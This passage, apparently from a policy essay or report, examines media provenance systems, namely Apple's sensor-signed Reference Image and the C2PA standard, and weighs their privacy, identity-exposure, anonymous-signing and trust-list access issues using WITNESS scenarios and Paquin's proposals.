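Hardware makers have begun to sign images earlier in the capture process. In March 2026, PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* described a proposal from ETH Zurich for a sensor chip that signs images, video and sound at the moment of capture. In September, Apple announced a commercial system for the iPhone 18 Pro called Apple Reference Image, which is its own design and does not implement C2PA.

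Apple (2026) explains that when the photographer turns on a special camera mode, the sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system receives it. Apple's servers later check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign that picture. The phone also obtains one time-stamp before the photograph and another after it, so the record shows that the picture was taken between those two times. If the design works as Apple describes, it would stop both the Nikon and the Pixel forgeries, because an image fed in from elsewhere would lack the sensor's signature.

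Apple also has an answer to the revocation problem. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company as saying it can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor, although the public can't tell which photographs share a sensor. But this approach requires everyone to rely on Apple's servers and signature.

Apple presents this approach as superior to C2PA, which it criticizes for attaching records after capture and for trusting every program in the editing chain. Apple is judging a competing system, however, and the two serve different purposes. A reference image shows what the sensor recorded but not how an editor later changed the published version, which is the history Jenks thought most useful. A sensor signature could provide a more reliable first record in a chain of C2PA manifests.

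Apple's system still can't distinguish a real scene from a picture of one. Someone can display an AI-generated flood on a good screen and photograph it, and the sensor will sign an accurate record of the light that reached it. Gregory (2026), a member of the human-rights group WITNESS, helped to assess C2PA's potential harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, he considers Apple's method the most reliable yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality. He adds that Apple doesn't specify in its technical paper whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens, as specialist camera apps have done for some time. Buchanan, writing before the launch, expected that a strong Apple system would push forgers towards photographing screens.

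## Privacy, creators' identity and control over who is trusted

Creators can't easily disown a record that is hard to forge. Suppose the photographer in the flooded street is gathering evidence that officials neglected a dam. A signed record of the time, place and camera makes the picture more convincing, but it could also help those officials find the photographer.

In the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (September 2025), Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon write that a manifest can include coordinates and altitude, exact times, the make of the lens and each edit. Readers normally see a short summary, but every company whose software handles the file can automatically read the whole record, except for any redacted parts. They quote an election specialist who tested C2PA on an observation mission and warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata", because the data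 can identify a particular phone and its owner.

### How a name or a pattern gets out

WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document human-rights abuses, makes the more detailed case in its July 2026 report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The report is built around seven invented scenarios, which illustrate how people could be exposed but not how often it happens.

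Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reprints a scenario about a documentary filmmaker. She uses production software that supports C2PA because her distributors abroad require it. During set-up she entered her name, email address and country. The program didn't tell her that it uses the identity assertion by default to attach her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but only in an advanced panel that she has never opened and that assumes knowledge of the specification. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press-freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

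Nobody in this story attacks anything, and every signature is valid. The danger is to people who don't know the record is there. If the filmmaker had known, she could have removed it in seconds, which is the weakness other critics complain about, but she would also have lost the evidence that the clip was genuine.

Leaving out a creator's name may not be enough to hide their identity. Times, places and device details from one file may reveal little, but WITNESS warns that someone who collects them from months of published pictures could map an activist's movements. In another scenario, a human-rights organisation submits footage of war crimes anonymously to protect its staff, but uses the same software to sign videos in its own name where its staff are safer. The software's signature on the anonymous footage matches the one in the organisation's public archive. Because very few people in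 the conflict zone use that software, the match points to the organisation's team.

This kind of matching depends on someone collecting many manifests. In 2025, the World Privacy Forum found few outside stores of manifests and no central one, so the risk will grow mainly if the standard succeeds.

Validation can also expose readers, because some validators contact a server to fetch a manifest or check a certificate. The server can log the reader's network address, rough location, the time and the file being checked. According to the extracts in Techdirt, WITNESS found that the specification requires neither consent nor disclosure for this. C2PA responds that it designed the standard mainly around data embedded in the file, which avoids most such requests. That holds only while the manifest stays in the file. The watermarks and fingerprints that Jenks recommends for lost manifests need a database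 lookup, so recovering a stripped manifest this way creates more of these logs.

WITNESS criticizes C2PA but doesn't want it to fail. According to *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025), the group joined the coalition at the start, helped write its guiding principles and pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it co-chairs. Jacobo Castellanos, lead author of the 2026 report, is a co-chair of the task force, according to his Tech Policy Press profile. At the launch, which WITNESS describes in *Trustworthy by Design*, he called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for safeguards against surveillance. His work on the standard makes these criticisms harder to dismiss as hostility or ignorance.

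### What the coalition's safeguards cover

Jenks did not mention privacy in his 2023 speech in Washington, although the application he presented put location stamps on photographs from a war zone. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic raised the subject instead. According to the CSIS transcript, he said the team wanted the application to be "privacy first" and chose damaged cultural sites for the pilot because they were inanimate objects in known places, which lowered the risk. That choice was sensible, but the pilot therefore did not test the harder case of photographs of people.

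The coalition replies that it built privacy into the standard's design, starting with the choice of whether to use it. C2PA (2025) describes adoption as "global, opt-in". In the April 2023 specification, C2PA said that creators and publishers "always have control" over whether a file carries provenance data and which data it carries. By version 2.2, C2PA only "strongly encouraged" companies to offer that control. The newer wording is more accurate, because a standards body can't decide how a company sets up its software and so couldn't guarantee that control.

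A creator can also redact a record. To hide where the flood picture was taken, the editing program deletes the camera's location assertion or overwrites it with zeros, and notes the redaction in its own manifest. The assertion's label stays visible, so a reader can tell what kind of information is missing. The program is not allowed to delete the list of edits or the hash of the image.

C2PA warns that even after the location is deleted from a picture, a search may turn up an earlier manifest that still contains it if a watermark or fingerprint links the picture to a database. The coalition recommends letting creators keep their manifests out of such databases or delete them later, but each database's operator decides whether to allow this.

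These warnings come from the coalition's harms assessment. WITNESS led the work, which included consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok, and the current version lists 38 potential harms. In it, C2PA accepts that states could misuse the system for surveillance, including by passing laws. The assessment also covered the filmmaker's problem two years beforehand, with entries on accidental disclosure and on AI tools that copy a user's sign-in details into the credential.

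C2PA's remedies for privacy harms are weaker than its analysis of them. In its table of responses, C2PA (2024) repeats nearly the same text for one harm after another: the standard doesn't require sensitive information, guidance advises companies to get consent, and the coalition should lobby against abusive laws. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, and Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory worry that some could use it to suggest falsely that they had dealt with human-rights concerns. C2PA calls the assessment an ongoing process, but the table that accompanies version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, is still dated June 2024.

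The most substantial safeguard was the removal of people's names from the core standard, which the specification's version history dates to January 2024. CAWG formed a month later and approved the first version of its optional replacement, *Identity Assertion* (2024), on 9 September. People can use it through an intermediary, which gathers and verifies evidence of their identity, such as a social media account or a driving licence, and issues a credential that ties them to one particular file.

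This is an improvement, since a camera or an editing program can now produce a complete and valid record with no name in it. However, the filmmaker's software used this optional assertion. C2PA could truthfully say that its standard didn't require her name, but the name would still be in the file.

Some supporters of the standard also consider identity very important. *Proving Identity in Provenance*, from the Adobe-run Content Authenticity Initiative, calls it "essential for restoring trust online" that creators can prove who they are and audiences can see the proof. Jenks's own argument depends on readers learning which news organisation published a picture. An agency could satisfy him by naming itself but not the photographer, as long as nobody can trace the signature back to the photographer.

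### Signing anonymously

Christian Paquin, who wrote the Microsoft report with Jenks and ten others, has worked on that last condition. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, he explains that the certificates C2PA requires can always be traced, because an issuer can recognise any certificate it has issued. He compares four ways to protect signers.

| Method | Can readers link one signer's files? | Can the issuer trace the signature? | Status |
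|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Possible now |
| New certificate for every file | No | Yes | In use on the Pixel 10 |
| Unlinkable signature | No | No | Prototype; needs a change to the standard |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Prototype; current validators can't read the result |

A self-signed certificate suits an artist who wants to build a reputation under a pseudonym, but a validator that relies on the trust list won't treat it as trusted, because no listed issuer vouches for it. Pixel phones use a new certificate for each file, and Google says it can't link an owner's pictures. Owners have to take this largely on faith, because nothing in a photograph can confirm how Google runs its servers.

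The other two methods would remove the need for that trust. With an unlinkable signature, an issuer signs a credential containing several facts about the photographer, such as their name and employer. For each picture, the photographer creates a new proof that reveals only the facts they choose, perhaps just that they work for a particular news agency. Neither readers nor the agency can tell which employee created the proof.

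A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The photographer signs the picture as usual, and a program then replaces the signature with a proof that the picture was signed with a valid certificate from a trusted issuer and has not been changed since. Paquin considers this very promising because cameras and issuers would not need to change.

He has built working demonstrations of both, one using what he calls a "toy credential". These are his own experiments, and his post mentions no commitment to them from Microsoft or C2PA. He aims to hide only the signer, so a manifest with an anonymous signature could still contain the location, the time and the name of an unusual program, which is how WITNESS's human-rights organisation revealed its identity. Hiding the signer from the issuer would also make it harder still to find all the forgeries from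 one compromised phone.

### Whether creators can still refuse

An opt-in choice means little if the software makes it for the user. Software that left names out by default and showed a preview of the record before each export would have protected the filmmaker. C2PA already recommends such a preview. It could require one for certification, so that any company that wants its signatures trusted would have to provide it.

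A distributor's demands are harder to deal with. The filmmaker could have changed her settings, but she couldn't have dropped C2PA without losing her distributors. In its table, C2PA anticipates that employers might require such tools and that creators might need credentials to sell their work or rank well on social media, but it did not expect platforms with a broad user base to demand them. Paquin is less sure that credentials will stay optional. He imagines platforms flagging or prioritising files with a verified origin, much as the web came to favour encrypted sites. Photographers could still refuse to use credentials, but fewer people would then see their pictures.

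Governments could remove the choice. WITNESS describes a law that would make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. The law would require no change to the specification, and its use of identity assertions would be technically indistinguishable from a legitimate one. WITNESS thinks the more immediate danger is a well-meaning regulator who requires C2PA without understanding what it can reveal.

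Techdirt goes further and treats identity requirements as close to inevitable once marking is compulsory. Current laws don't yet support that view, since neither California's rules nor the European Union's require creators' names. In the filmmaker's case, a commercial contract and a bad default caused the harm without any law. Amateurs therefore probably still have a real choice about opting in, while freelancers who depend on a few buyers probably have the least.

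Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory propose a body, independent of the companies, the certificate issuers and C2PA, to examine products that follow the specification but harm people. Its findings could lead to the revocation of certificates, which would help enforce C2PA's principles. In June 2025 the proposal was still a concept.

### Who gets onto the trust list

The change that took names out of the core standard also made it harder for small organisations to sign for themselves. Before version 2.0, a program could sign on behalf of a person or a newsroom and didn't have to be on any trust list. Now only hardware and software can sign, with a certificate from a listed issuer. C2PA acknowledges that individuals and small organisations "may face higher barriers" as a result.

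The consequences depend on how validators treat signers who are not on the trust list. Manifests from these signers can still count as well-formed or valid, but not as trusted. The World Privacy Forum found that one early adopter showed users a credential only if its issuer was on the list. In an example from C2PA's design guidance, a file with an unrecognised signer carries the words "untrusted edit". An election researcher told the group that such warnings would confuse people and make them distrust honest material.

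Prominent supporters have encouraged people to distrust content without provenance. At the 2023 event, Andy Parsons of Adobe said he expected consumers to treat such content "with a certain skepticism, as they should". His colleague Dana Rao said that if a presidential message lacks an authenticity symbol, "you shouldn't believe it". In its public harms assessment, however, C2PA says that some creators have good reasons not to use the tools and that nobody should dismiss their work for it. If audiences follow Parsons and Rao, a community newsroom that doesn't use the tools will lose credibility for reasons unrelated to its reporting.

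Critics also object to who runs the system. C2PA (2024) listed nine steering committee members in August 2024, and companies as large as Sony and Meta have held seats. Far more organisations use the standard than govern it, since C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. Kaye and Dixon reported that, as of July 2025, very little was public about the tests for certification or the people who managed the trust list. C2PA has since partly answered that complaint by publishing requirements and a list of certified products, but the industry still sets those requirements.

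Jenks addressed access only indirectly in 2023, when he told the Washington audience that the coalition's members included NGOs and news and press organisations. WITNESS's influence on the guiding principles shows that membership can matter. But Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory say WITNESS had that influence because it arrived early, with money and specialist knowledge, and that other groups shouldn't have to depend on the same luck.

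Jenks's principle that readers choose whom to trust is a better answer to the charge that big firms decide whose media is believable. The trust list doesn't rate publishers, so a propagandist with a certified phone gets the same technical result as a BBC reporter. But a reader who sees "trusted" on one picture and "untrusted" on another is unlikely to know that the words describe the signing certificate.

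C2PA's other defence is that its specification is open and has free software libraries. A small developer can therefore build a signing tool, but the tool still needs a certificate from a listed issuer before standard validators will trust it. According to the version history, validators may also add their own trust lists. A group of community newsrooms could publish such a list, but it would help them only if the platforms where people see their work agreed to use it.

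Most small publishers don't need to certify anything. The Conformance Program tests products, so a newsroom can buy a certified camera or editing program and add its name with an identity assertion. It needs certification only if it builds its own tool, which must pass the program's assessment before it can get a certificate. C2PA names this barrier in its harms assessment but doesn't estimate the cost.

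Certified products can also be hard to obtain. One camera maker planned to offer its C2PA feature only to selected media outlets, through a separate upgrade licence. C2PA also expects that signing tools won't work in pirated software, which would exclude some of the people least able to afford licensed software.

The validator must then be able to recognise the identity in an assertion. Paquin points to IPTC's list of verified news publishers, which helps validators recognise established outlets. This suits a local paper better than certifying software, because the test is whether the paper is a genuine news organisation. A new or informal outlet, such as a group of residents filming the flood, may struggle to meet that test too, and its access would then depend on IPTC as well as C2PA.
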